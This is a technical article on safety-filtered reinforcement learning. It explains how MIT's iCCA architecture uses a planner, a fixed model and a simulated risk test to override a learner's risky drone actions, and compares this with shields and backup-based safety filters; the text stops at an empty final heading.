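# Safety-filtered reinforcement learning with a planner and a fixed environment model

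## Why a learner needs a safety check, and how the parts fit together

Safety-filtered reinforcement learning lets a program, the learner, learn by trial and error on equipment that a bad trial could destroy. At each step the learner proposes an action. A second program, the planner, computes its own action from a fixed description of how the equipment and its surroundings behave. A safety test estimates the risk of the learner's proposal, and if the risk is too high, the system carries out the planner's action instead. Alborz Geramifard, Joshua Redding, Jonathan How and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the version described here for teams of drones with limited fuel, and named it the intelligent Cooperative Control Architecture (iCCA). *Intelligent Cooperative Control Architecture* (Geramifard, Redding and How, 2013) gives the fullest account of it.

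### What the learner does

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

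For example, a drone flies along a line of five places, numbered 0 to 4, with its base at 0. A state is the drone's place and its remaining fuel. At each step the drone moves one place or waits. Moving uses one unit of fuel, and so does waiting, except at the base, where waiting uses none. The fuel rule comes from *Actor-Critic Policy Learning in Cooperative Planning* (Redding, Geramifard and colleagues, 2010), which applied it to drones visiting a network of targets. A drone that runs out of fuel away from the base crashes.

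A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. The value of an action is the total discounted reward to expect from taking it once and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting in state s with action a.

The optimal policy takes the action with the highest value in every state. A model is a description of the transition probabilities and rewards, and a program with a correct model and enough computing time can calculate the optimal policy without moving a single drone. The learners in the iCCA papers have no model. They estimate values from experience, for instance with a method called SARSA, after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. After each step SARSA corrects the old estimate by a fraction α of its error:

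Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and the next action. The correction applies only to actions the learner has taken, so the learner has to try some that currently look worse. This is called exploration, and the iCCA papers use two rules for it.

Under the ε-greedy rule the learner takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time, and with a small probability ε picks one at random. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the best-looking action has a probability of 92.5% and each of the others 2.5%. (The formula printed in the 2011 and 2013 papers gives the best action only 1 − ε, so its probabilities fall slightly short of one; the missing ε/4 belongs to the best action.)

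In softmax choice, the learner keeps a preference ρ(s, a) for each action and chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(ρ(s, a)/τ), so actions with higher preferences are more likely. The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. If two actions have preferences 1 and 0, the learner picks the preferred one 73% of the time at τ = 1 and almost always at τ = 0.1. Softmax choice is used in actor-critic learners, which store the policy (the actor) separately from the value estimates (the critic).

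### Why neither part is enough alone

Neither exploration rule accounts for damage. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on controlling gas turbines, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) pointed out that both are unsafe because a random choice will sometimes be fatal. Geramifard and colleagues note that a learner might send a drone with little fuel to a remote location solely to find out what happens there, which no human operator would accept.

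A large penalty for crashing does not solve this, because the learner has to crash to receive it. The penalty also arrives late. If the drone on the line reaches place 4 with 2 units left, it can still fly, but it needs 4 units to get home and will run dry whatever it does. Hans and colleagues call such a state "supercritical", meaning that no policy can guarantee avoiding damage from there. In their turbine simulation, many states that look harmless by the current reward are supercritical. A check that looked only one step ahead for an empty tank would let the drone fly to place 4.

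A planner could control the drones without a learner, but a detailed model quickly becomes too large to solve. For two drones and seven places, Geramifard and colleagues needed about a day to compute the optimal policy over more than 100 million combinations of state and action. With ten places there are about 9 billion combinations, and they could not compute the policy. Planners for teams of vehicles therefore work from simplified models, often ones in which every move succeeds.

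Geramifard and colleagues illustrate this problem with a teaching example in which a drone has to cross a grid from one corner to the opposite one without entering certain danger cells, which destroy it. At each move there is a 30% chance that wind pushes the drone into a random free neighbouring cell. The planner's model has no wind, so the planner picks the shortest route that avoids the danger cells. This route runs right beside them, but its risk is zero under the model. In the wind, the drone completes the mission 29% of the time. The optimal policy, computed with the wind included, takes wider turns and succeeds 80% of the time.

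The example is somewhat loaded, since the model omits wind, the feature of the environment that matters most. But it does show that a planner's actions are safe only according to its model. It also shows what a learner can add. By collecting rewards in the real wind, a learner can discover that wider turns earn more reward, which the planner can never discover from its fixed model.

### The loop

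The 2010 template for iCCA has a planner, a learning algorithm and a module called "performance analysis", whose duties the designer can choose. In the drone work this module is the safety test. It needs a list of constrained states, meaning states that the system must not enter, such as a drone out of fuel. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The planner computes its action for the current state from the fixed model.
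2. The learner proposes an action from its own policy.
3. The safety test uses the same model to estimate the probability of reaching a constrained state if the drone takes the proposed action once and follows the planner afterwards.
4. If the estimate is below a risk threshold, ψ, the system executes the proposal. Otherwise it executes the planner's action, which is an override.
5. The environment returns a reward and a new state, and the learner updates its estimates.

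In one version, the learner proposes an action with a probability that rises with experience, and the planner acts the rest of the time. The learner can also start from the planner's policy, so that it begins near a sensible plan and needs fewer trials. All versions assume that the system observes the full state at every step, including the fuel gauges.

Every move on the line succeeds, so the test only has to check whether the drone would have enough fuel left after the proposed action to fly straight home. The planner in this example simply flies towards the base.

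| Drone is at | Learner proposes | Fuel left afterwards | Fuel needed to get home | What the system executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| place 2, 4 units | move to 3 | 3 | 3 | the move to 3 |
| place 3, 3 units | move to 4 | 2 | 4 | the planner's move to 2 |
| place 2, 2 units | wait | 1 | 2 | the planner's move to 1 |

The move to place 3 passes the test with no margin. After that, only moves toward home pass, and both waiting at place 3 and flying on to place 4 would fail.

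An induction shows why the arrangement works. Suppose the drone has at least one unit of fuel for each place it must cover to reach the base. The test accepts only proposals that keep this true. The planner's move home also keeps it true, because it uses one unit and shortens the distance by one. A drone that starts with enough fuel to return will therefore always have enough, whatever the learner proposes. This argument assumes the model is correct. If a move can fail and still burn fuel, a drone at place 3 with 3 units may never reach the base.

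### "Cooperative" and "fixed"

Both words are easy to misread. "Cooperative" refers to planning for a team of vehicles, in which the planner divides targets among several drones so that they do not duplicate one another's work. It does not describe the relation between planner and learner, although the MIT papers blur this distinction by calling the combined system a "cooperative learner". The loop also works with a single vehicle, such as the drone in the windy grid.

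"Fixed" (also called "static" in the papers) means that nothing updates the model while the learner learns. A fixed model can still include chance, such as a 5% probability that a move fails. If the model is wrong, it stays wrong however much data the drones collect. While the learner's estimates change with experience, the planner's action for a given state and the test's result for a given state and proposal stay the same, apart from sampling noise in the risk estimate.

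### How the method developed

The architecture began as a general template. In *An Intelligent Cooperative Control Architecture*, How, Choi and colleagues (2009) proposed extending existing planners for teams of drones with learning methods and real-time observations. The conference version, by Redding, Geramifard and colleagues, followed under the same title in July 2010. Later that year, Redding and colleagues filled in the template with an actor-critic learner, a task-assignment planner and a module that overrides risky proposals.

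That module's task was easy because it had access to the exact dynamics of the simulated world, where movement and fuel use involved no chance. In *UAV Cooperative Control with Stochastic Risk Models* (2011), Geramifard, Redding and colleagues replaced it with a test that simulates many possible futures in the planner's own model, which may include chance, and counts how often a drone ends up in a constrained state. When moves can fail, the test estimates a probability, so the method needs a risk threshold. The paper also extended the method to learners such as SARSA that do not store a policy separately.

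The next step was to move the model out of the planner and, instead of keeping it fixed, update it from the transitions that the drones experienced. *Model Estimation Within Planning and Learning* describes this method, first as a 2011 workshop paper by Geramifard, Redding and colleagues, and then as a 2012 conference paper by Geramifard and colleagues. The 2013 journal article presents the fixed and adaptive approaches together as three control loops, two with a fixed model and one with an adaptive model.

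### Older and newer relatives

The idea of backing up an untrusted controller with a trusted one predates iCCA. Lui Sha described it in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His Simplex architecture, as Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it, combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) states that the system should reject any command that might lead to instability and execute all others, even if nobody can establish that they are correct.

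Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is sophisticated and hard to verify. A secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747 and used for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. The drone on the line follows a similar rule and may go anywhere from which the planner can still bring it home. Sha asks for a stronger backup, however, in the form of a simple component that engineers have formally verified, while Geramifard and colleagues assume that the planner is safe according to the model.

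Hans and colleagues came closer to iCCA, with a learner, a "safety function" that rates an action before the system executes it, and a backup policy that leads the system back to safe states. They had no model to simulate, so they estimated the safety function from data the learner had already gathered. Geramifard and colleagues dismissed the method as inapplicable where chance is involved. This seems a little too strong, because Hans and colleagues also define their terms for uncertain transitions and list the analysis of such cases as unfinished work. However, their definitions do run into trouble in these cases, because they require a guarantee that no damage will ever occur. If each move has a 5% chance of failing and burning fuel, a long enough run of failures can strand any drone that has left its base, so only a drone that never takes off meets the requirement. A risk threshold avoids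 this problem but allows some crashes.

Later authors use other names for the same arrangement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) calls the checking component a "shield" and distinguishes two positions for it. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, like iCCA, lets the learner choose and overwrites the choice only if it is unsafe. A shield differs in that it enforces a formal specification, a precise logical statement of what must never happen. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes the ideal as intervening if and only if a violation would otherwise be certain. The iCCA test instead uses an estimated probability, and ψ sets how much of it to tolerate.

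"Safety filter" is the broader term, common in control engineering. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) defines it by a fallback policy, a monitor that decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, and an intervention scheme that replaces the action if it does not. In iCCA these are the planner's policy, the safety test and the override. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) uses nearly the same definition for reinforcement learning and notes that researchers have studied the intervention scheme much less than the other two components. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three current designs that use trusted backups by the set of states in which each leaves the proposed action unchanged. A filter with a larger set interferes less often while keeping its own safety guarantee.

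## Choosing the planner and the fixed model

The planner supplies the substitute action and the policy that the safety test simulates after each proposal. Geramifard and colleagues accept any planner that returns safe policies quickly. In practice, the planner must respond within one control step, have an action for every state the learner can reach, and produce a policy that is safe under the model the test uses.

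### What the planner must be able to do

The test runs the planner many times, so each planner action has to take much less time than the overall limit. Simulating five futures of eight steps each takes up to 35 planner actions for a single proposal. In the MIT drone simulations, a run of 100,000 steps took at most 40 minutes, or about 24 milliseconds per step for planning, testing and learning together. If the test runs out of time, the system can count the proposal as unsafe, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) suggests for a filter that simulates a backup policy in much the same way. The planner must still finish in time, because the system then needs its action.

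The planner also has to work from wherever the drone ends up, because each accepted proposal can take the drone off a route planned from the base. It can use a table that covers every state, or make a new plan at every step.

The third condition matters because the test's estimate includes any risk that the planner adds after the proposed action. If the planner adds none, the estimate measures only the risk of the proposed action. But if the planner is unsafe under the test's model, the test counts the planner's risk against the learner's proposal.

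The line of five places shows how badly this can go. Instead of only flying home, a planner could fly the drone outward as long as it would still have enough fuel to return, then turn back. In this planner's model, each move uses one unit of fuel, so with 8 units the drone reaches place 4 and gets home on its last unit. Now suppose the test uses a different model, in which a headwind makes every move towards the base use two units.

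At the base, the learner proposes to wait, which is very safe. The test simulates the wait and then the planner's flight, in which the drone reaches place 4, turns back and runs out of fuel at place 2. The test therefore rejects the proposal, and the system executes the planner's action, which starts the same flight. If the learner later proposes to turn back at place 1, the simulated drone reaches the base, but the planner sends it out again with the remaining fuel and it runs out. The test rejects every proposal along the route for this reason, whatever the risk threshold. The drone flies just as it would without a learner, and it is no safer, because the system never tests the planner's own action.

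Geramifard and colleagues (2012) warn that the same collapse to the planner's policy can happen when the test receives an updated model and the planner keeps an old one. With a fixed model, the designer can prevent this by having the test and the planner read the same description. But this helps only if the planner uses the whole description, and fast team planners usually leave out the part about chance.

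### Value iteration for small problems

Value iteration does use all of it. The method keeps a value V(s) for every state and repeatedly applies the update

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the transition probability and R the reward. Once the values stop changing, the planner stores the best action for each state in a table. During learning it only has to look actions up, so both speed and coverage are assured. Geramifard and colleagues used it for the windy grid, which has 70 cells and four actions.

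The resulting policy is optimal for the reward but may still be unsafe. The optimal policy for the windy grid fails one mission in five. A planner that followed it would exceed a 10% risk threshold on its own, and the test would reject proposals because of the planner's risk. A designer should therefore estimate that risk under the model before setting the threshold.

For teams of drones, the table becomes too large. Redding and colleagues describe a state by each drone's place and fuel, the time step, and one bit per target that records whether a drone has collected that target's reward. Each additional target doubles the number of states, and each additional drone multiplies it by the number of places times the number of fuel levels.

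### CBBA for teams of drones

The MIT group therefore turned to the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA). *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced it for fleets without a central computer. It works like an auction with two alternating phases. In the first, each drone builds an ordered list of tasks, its bundle, by repeatedly adding the task that raises its score most. In the second, neighbouring drones exchange the highest bid they know of for each task and who made it. An outbid drone gives up the task, and the phases repeat until all the lists agree.

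Suppose drone A bids 90 for target X and then 40 for target Y, which is worth less to it after flying to X. Drone B bids 70 for X and then 30 for Y. After the drones exchange bids, A holds both targets. B rebuilds its bundle without X, and because Y alone is worth 50 to it, it outbids A's 40. A keeps X and B takes Y. Choi and colleagues proved that the CBBA auction always ends without conflicts, and that its result cannot fall below a certain quality, if a task never becomes more valuable as the bundle grows. This property is called diminishing marginal gain.

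The algorithm is fast because it never enumerates states. With Nₜ tasks, Nₐ drones and at most Lₜ tasks per drone, building a bundle takes on the order of NₜLₜ operations. Redding and colleagues give an upper limit of max{Nₜ, LₜNₐ} × D rounds, where D is the largest number of radio links between any two drones. If two drones in direct contact share five targets and each may take any number of them, the limit is 10 rounds.

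Redding and colleagues used an extended version that handles time windows and fuel costs, and barred each drone from bidding on a sequence of tasks that needs more fuel than it has left. The fuel needed has to include the flight home, or the drone will be stranded after the last task in the bundle. In some missions, tasks also depend on one another. For example, a task may be worth something only if another drone has done a different one first. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, by Whitten, Choi and colleagues, extends CBBA to such cases.

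Other team planners gain speed through different restrictions. Of those that Geramifard and colleagues review, one handles six vehicles but also assumes that every move succeeds. Another handles random outcomes and 20 tasks but cannot assign several vehicles to a task that needs them at the same time.

### What a deterministic model hides

CBBA cannot represent chance, so in the iCCA papers the shared model is made deterministic before CBBA uses it. Each random event is replaced by the outcome with the highest expected value. For example, a move with an 80% chance of succeeding and earning 100 becomes a move that always succeeds and earns 80.

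This conversion preserves the average reward but discards what happens in the remaining 20% of cases, so CBBA plans the same way whether the drone stays where it is or crashes. This is the most serious omission for a planner meant to be safe.

The conversion also makes CBBA miss opportunities. In the MIT scenario with seven places, one target is worth 300 and a visit succeeds 60% of the time, so CBBA treats it as a certain 180. If a visit fails, the target remains open. CBBA replans at every step, so it can account for the failure afterwards, but it never reserves fuel for a second attempt. Two drones that visit together also have a better chance of success, 84% if their attempts are independent, which gives an expected reward of 252. CBBA never plans a joint visit because it assigns each target to one drone. A learner can discover both options from the rewards it receives.

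### Holding fuel back

Geramifard and colleagues reduced the safety problem without changing CBBA, by telling it that the drones have less fuel than they really do. Their conservative CBBA first subtracts 3 units from every drone and runs the auction. Any drone that then has no feasible plan gets one unit back, and the auction runs again. This should continue until every drone has a plan or has its full fuel again. (The loop condition printed in both papers would keep the program running at that point, so it is better not to copy it.)

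The figure of 3 is the diameter of the map, which is the most moves the drone needs to fly between any two places by the shortest route. No target is more than 3 moves from the base, so the reserve would be enough for a complete extra flight home.

In a simulation where each move had a 5% chance of failing and still burning fuel, a team using ordinary CBBA lost a drone or missed the return deadline in about 26% of missions. With the conservative version, this fell to about 0.2%, but performance dropped from 81% to 75% on a scale from the worst possible policy to the best. The conservative version seems the better backup for a learner, because the learner can win back some of the lost reward but cannot fix a planner that loses drones.

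In the line world, one spare unit of fuel makes a crash much less likely. Suppose again that 5% of moves fail and burn a unit, and that the drone keeps the same destination after a failure. A trip to place 4 and back takes eight successful moves. With exactly 8 units, the drone crashes with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. With 9 units, it can still complete the trip after one failure, and the probability of a crash falls to 7%. The next table compares a planner that uses all its fuel with one that holds back a unit.

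| Fuel at the base | Furthest trip, no reserve | Crash probability | Furthest trip, 1 unit held back | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | place 4 | 34% | place 3 | 0.6% |
| 7 | place 3 | 4.4% | place 3 | 4.4% |
| 6 | place 3 | 26% | place 2 | 0.2% |
| 5 | place 2 | 2.3% | place 2 | 2.3% |

The reserve rules out the furthest place only when the drone has an even number of units. A return trip always takes an even number of moves, so a drone with an odd number has one unit left over anyway. Holding back 3 units would confine a drone with 8 units to places 1 and 2. The learner may still propose going further. If the drone then has too little fuel for a plan with the full reserve, conservative CBBA releases reserved units until it finds a plan that gets the drone home.

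### Writing the list of constrained states

The test requires a definition of failure, which the designer supplies in iCCA as a function that returns 1 for a constrained state and 0 for any other. In the windy grid, the function returns 1 in the danger cells. For the drones, it returns 1 if any drone has run out of fuel or is away from the base when the mission ends. The mission ends after 8 steps in the scenario with seven places and after 11 in the one with ten.

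The function can only refer to what the state contains, and the end-of-mission condition is the reason why the state includes the time step. A drone at place 3 with 6 units has twice the fuel it needs to get home. If only two steps remain, it will still miss the deadline, and a test without a clock would miss this. For the line world the complete rule is:

constrained(place, fuel, time) = 1 if place ≠ 0 and (fuel = 0 or time = 8), otherwise 0.

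The condition place ≠ 0 covers both cases, since a drone that lands at the base with an empty tank has not crashed. Such details are easy to get wrong, and the test enforces the rule exactly as written. The learner's rewards should apply the crash penalty to the same events. In the drone missions, this penalty equals the sum of all target rewards, so no combination of targets is worth a crash.

Some failures can't be detected from the next state alone. For example, a drone may pass through forbidden place 2 while moving from place 1 to place 3 in a single action, even though both endpoints are allowed. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) therefore records in the new state whether the motion touched a forbidden region. Other rules depend on the order of events, such as a ban on entering an area before receiving clearance. For these rules, *RECREG*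 (2026) adds a small memory to the state that tracks progress through the relevant sequence. The bits that record collected rewards in the drone missions are a simple memory of the same kind.

### Other kinds of backup

A drone mission ends after a fixed number of steps, and the planner only has to keep the drone safe until then. A car or a walking robot has no fixed end point, so Bastani builds the backup around safe equilibrium points, states in which the robot can stay at rest, such as standing upright. A recovery policy brings the robot to one of these points, and an equilibrium policy keeps it there. In the line world, the base is an equilibrium because waiting there burns no fuel. Bastani also mentions a hovering quadcopter, but a drone with limited fuel will eventually crash if it keeps hovering.

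Some equilibria are unstable. For example, a pole balanced on a cart topples at the slightest disturbance. For such equilibria, Bastani uses a linear quadratic regulator, a controller whose corrections are a linear function of the deviation from equilibrium. A separate calculation gives a region around the equilibrium in which this controller is provably safe. The proof assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic.

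The recovery policy does not need its own safety proof and can be learned with reinforcement learning. The filter simulates it after every proposal and rejects the proposal if the robot would not reach a safe region in time. A poor recovery policy therefore reduces performance but does not make the robot less safe. Without a recovery policy, the filter would accept only moves between equilibrium points, and the robot would never start moving.

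A stabilising controller is easier to verify than a team planner, but it ignores the task. For example, it brakes a car to a halt when the car might hit an obstacle, even if the car could have steered around it. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) keeps the simple backup to decide whether a state is safe, and adds a second planner to look for a substitute action that also makes progress. On 13 benchmarks, its filter intervened 76% less often than Bastani's and achieved 29% higher returns. iCCA uses one planner, CBBA, for both jobs. Because CBBA already pursues the mission's targets, iCCA has less to gain from separating them, but its safety depends on a more complicated program.

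A backup controller needs a safety margin when the dynamics are random. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) uses a controller that plans a path surrounded by a tube wide enough to contain the disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) returns to a linear controller because a simple backup makes the safety proof easier, and the proof then holds for any learned policy. However, it assumes that the designer already has this controller and a region in which it is safe, and finding them is most of the work for many machines.

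All these filters test a proposal by simulating one fixed backup. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes a predictive safety filter, which instead searches at each step for any sequence of actions that would lead to safety. This filter can approve proposals after which the fixed backup would fail, but it must solve an optimisation problem within the control step.

Another way to get a better backup is to learn it. *RECREG* trains a task policy and a backup policy at the same time, and as the backup improves, the task policy may act in more states. Early in training, though, the filter can let unsafe actions through. *ProSh* (2025) relies on a learned estimate of the backup's future safety costs, which the designer can train alongside the task policy, train on data from other policies, or compute in advance. Computing it in advance is the natural choice for drones that must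 be safe from their first flight. The designer trains the backup in the fixed model and leaves it unchanged once the drones take off.

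## Testing whether a proposed action is safe

The safety test takes the current state and the learner's proposed action and classifies the action as safe or unsafe. In iCCA, it does this by simulating the action in the fixed model. The designer sets the number of simulations M, the maximum number of steps H in each simulation, and the risk threshold ψ.

### The simulation, step by step

Geramifard and colleagues wrote the test as a short program:

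1. Draw a next state from the model, given the current state and the proposed action.
2. While this state is not constrained, the mission has not ended and the simulation has run for fewer than H steps, draw a further state using the planner's action.
3. Record 1 if the last state is constrained and 0 if it is not.
4. Do this M times and average the records. The average is the estimated risk.
5. Accept the proposal if the estimate is below ψ.

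The proposal uses up the first of the H steps, so the planner supplies at most H − 1 actions. A constrained state ends the simulation at once, so a simulated drone cannot crash and then fly home. (In the 2013 article the threshold has the symbol ε, which also stands for the exploration rate there.)

After the proposed action, the planner controls the rest of the simulation because the system can hand control to the planner at any later step. The test therefore estimates the risk of letting the learner act once. If the test simulated the learner's policy instead, it would reject harmless actions because of mistakes the learner might make later, even though later tests could catch them.

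### When one simulation is enough

In a deterministic model every simulation of the same proposal ends the same way. One simulation then settles the matter, the estimated risk is either 0 or 1, and any ψ above 0 and up to 1 gives the same test. (At ψ = 0 the test would reject everything, because no estimate is below 0.)

Geramifard and colleagues ran a single simulation in their first experiments. One was enough because the only randomness in their drone model was in the rewards, which did not affect locations, fuel or time. A failed visit to a target might change the planner's route, but every route ended at the base. Their stated reason, that the model was static, is not quite right, because a static model with a 5% chance of a failed move still needs many simulations.

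The test can check fuel without simulation. Before learning starts, the Floyd–Warshall algorithm computes the shortest route between every pair of places, which takes 7³ = 343 elementary steps for seven places. The test then subtracts the fuel needed for the proposed action and checks whether enough remains for the shortest route home. This takes one subtraction and one comparison per drone, and no planner actions.

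Geramifard and colleagues report that the shortcut gives the same answers as the simulation. As they describe it, though, the shortcut checks only fuel, so it would pass a drone that has enough fuel to get home but not enough time. The test would catch this if it compared the distance home with the remaining fuel or the remaining steps, whichever is smaller.

### A proof for a correct, deterministic model

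The argument that the drone on the line would not run out of energy applies to any deterministic model, as long as the model is correct. The function f(s, a) gives the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s, and π(s) is the planner's action in s. A state s is recoverable if the sequence s, f(s, π(s)) and so on, in which the planner chooses every action, contains no constrained state.

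The claim is that a system starting in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states, whatever action the learner proposes. Suppose the current state s is recoverable.

- If the test accepts a proposal a, the simulation went to f(s, a) and then followed the planner without reaching a constrained state. So f(s, a) is recoverable by definition.
- If the test rejects the proposal, the system executes π(s). The next state is then the second one in the planner's sequence from s. No state in that sequence is constrained, so the planner can also avoid constrained states when it starts from the second one.

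Because the model is correct, the real next state is the one the model predicts, and the same argument applies at the next step. A recoverable state is never constrained, so the system never enters a constrained state.

The proof holds for any learner, even one that picks actions at random or picks actions that would crash the drone, but it assumes that the planner's action depends only on the state. A planner that breaks ties at random could depart from the action sequence that the test checked. To guard against this, the system can store the last plan that passed the test and follow it after a rejection.

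### How far ahead to simulate

An accepted simulation of H steps shows only that nothing goes wrong within those steps. Suppose the drone is at place 3 with 3 units and the learner proposes to fly to place 4. In the simulation, the drone reaches place 4 with 2 units, returns to place 3 with 1, and has none left when it reaches place 2. With H = 2, the simulation stops at place 3 and records no failure, so the test accepts the proposal even though the drone can no longer avoid running out after taking it.

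If the planner flies straight home, H = 4 is always enough on this line. Of the drones that can't get home, the one that lasts longest arrives at place 4 with 3 units, and its tank is empty in the fourth simulated state. If the planner may fly outward first, H has to cover the rest of the mission.

For a machine with no such end point, the test needs a rule for simulations that reach step H with nothing decided. iCCA counts them as safe. Bastani's filter counts them as unsafe unless the machine has reached a safe region. Bastani's rule keeps the proof valid for any H, so a small H leads to needless rejections rather than crashes.

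*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) shows that a short horizon can make a safety test ineffective. The test looked ten steps ahead in Pac-Man, where the player must avoid ghosts in a maze. In a small maze with one ghost, it raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the learner won no games with or without the test, because ten steps were too few to keep the player from being surrounded. However, with a longer horizon, errors in the model add up over more steps.

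### What chance does to the proof

Now suppose that 5% of moves on the line fail and still burn a unit of fuel, and that the model includes this. The drone is at place 2 with 4 units, and the learner proposes to move to place 3. If the move succeeds, the drone needs three successful moves in a row to get home, which has a probability of 0.95³, or 85.7%. If the move fails, the drone is still at place 2 with 3 units. It can then afford one more failure and gets home with a probability of 99.3%. The risk of the proposal is

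1 − (0.95 × 0.857 + 0.05 × 0.993) = 13.6%.

With ψ = 0.2, a test that computed this risk exactly would accept the move. The drone would then be at place 3 with 3 units, and its flight home would have a risk of 14.3%. If the first move home fails, the drone has 2 units left, is still three places from home, and will crash whatever it does. The test rejects every proposal from then on, and the planner flies the drone until the tank is empty.

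Both halves of the proof therefore fail. An accepted proposal can lead to a state from which no controller can keep the drone safe, and so can the planner's own action after a rejection.

A fixed threshold can also lead the system to choose the more dangerous action in states where every action is risky. With ψ = 0.1, the test at place 3 with 3 units rejects even a proposal to fly home. This does no harm on the line, where the planner flies home anyway. But if the planner's action elsewhere carries a risk of 30% and the learner proposes one with 15%, the test rejects the proposal and the system executes the planner's riskier action. The designer could avoid this by having the test also estimate the planner's risk and accept any proposal that is no riskier, which roughly doubles the number of simulations.

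### Sampling error

The test estimates the risk from M simulations. In experiments where the model included chance, Geramifard and colleagues used M = 5 and ψ = 0.2. The fraction of five simulations that fail can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, so a proposal passes only if none of them fails. A proposal with true risk p therefore passes with probability (1 − p)⁵. The next table compares this test with one that runs 50 simulations and accepts up to nine failures.

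| True risk of the proposal | Passes with 5 simulations | Passes with 50 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 59% | 98% |
| 20% | 33% | 44% |
| 40% | 8% | 0.1% |

With five simulations, the test often rejects actions whose risk is well below the threshold and sometimes accepts actions whose risk is far above it. The move from place 2 to place 3, which has a 13.6% risk, passes about 48% of the time. With 50 simulations it would pass 87% of the time. Lowering ψ from 0.2 to 0.01 would change nothing at M = 5, because all five simulations must finish without a failure at either value.

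Team size also matters, because a state is constrained if any drone has failed. If two drones each propose a move with a 13.6% risk of crashing, each move is below the threshold, but the chance that at least one drone crashes is 25.3%, which is above it.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of simulations, M, needed for a chosen accuracy. The probability that the estimated risk is off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2Mt²), whatever the true risk. For an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, the bound gives M ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 738. With H = 8, 738 simulations take up to 5,166 planner actions per proposal, compared with 35 for five simulations. Fewer simulations are enough when the risk is close to zero, because the simulated outcomes vary less.

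Repeated proposals make a risky action more likely to pass eventually. An action with a 40% risk passes a single test only 8% of the time, but if the learner proposes it on ten separate visits, it has a 55% chance of passing at least once. Reusing earlier simulations reduces this problem with little extra computation. They remain valid because neither the model nor the planner changes during learning. The system can keep a running count for each state and action and add five simulations at every test. After a hundred tests, the estimate uses 500 simulations, though the first few decisions in each state are still as unreliable as before.

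### Risk over a whole episode

Even an exact test of each step does not limit the risk of a whole mission. Suppose a drone flies past a danger cell ten times, and each time the wind has a 5% chance of blowing it in. Between passes the planner could always bring the drone home safely, so each proposal carries a risk of exactly 5%. A test with ψ = 0.1 accepts all ten proposals, and the probability of losing the drone is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

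Risks do not always add up like this. On a flight home from place 3 with 3 units, the estimates at successive steps are 14.3%, 9.8% and 5%. The total risk is still only 14.3%, because the later estimates are what remains of the first. To separate the two cases, write r(s) for the risk of following the planner from state s, and r(s, a) for the risk of taking action a first. Then

probability of failure = r(s₀) + expected sum over all steps of [r(sₜ, aₜ) − r(sₜ)].

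The term in brackets is the risk that a step adds. It is zero when the planner acts and 5% each time the agent passes the danger cell. iCCA compares ψ with r(s, a), which does not distinguish new risk from existing risk.

A designer can still set a limit for the whole episode by dividing it among the steps. With a planner that adds no risk, a limit of 5% over ten steps means ψ = 0.005. Ruling out such small risks takes many simulations. If the true risk is 0.5%, it takes 598 simulations to bring the chance of seeing no failure below 5%. With H = 10, those simulations require up to 5,382 planner actions for each proposal.

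### Shields that tolerate no risk

When the safety-relevant part of the model is small, the designer can compute risks exactly before learning starts and store them in a table, which is how shields work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* generates the shield automatically from a specification in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, such as "whenever the tank is empty, the drone is at the base". The shield does not depend on how the learner works, but it requires at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

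Software usually turns the formula into a safety automaton, which *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them as events occur. Some states are safe, and once the automaton enters an unsafe state, it can never return to a safe one.

The shield then has to find every state from which failure is avoidable. It can do this in rounds, each removing the states where every action leads to a failure or to a state already removed. On the line, if moves always succeed and the deadline is ignored, the first round removes places 2, 3 and 4 with 1 unit of fuel, because every action there leads to an empty tank away from the base. The second round removes places 3 and 4 with 2 units, the third removes place 4 with 3 units, and the fourth removes nothing. The shield accepts any action that leads to one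 of the remaining states.

Here the shield gives the same result as iCCA, because the drone can do no better than fly straight home. In general, a shield accepts more actions because it considers every way to stay safe, not only the planner's. But a shield of this kind treats an action as unsafe if it could lead to failure, however unlikely. If 5% of moves fail, it keeps the drone at the base, as would the guarantee that Hans and colleagues require.

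### Shields that allow some risk

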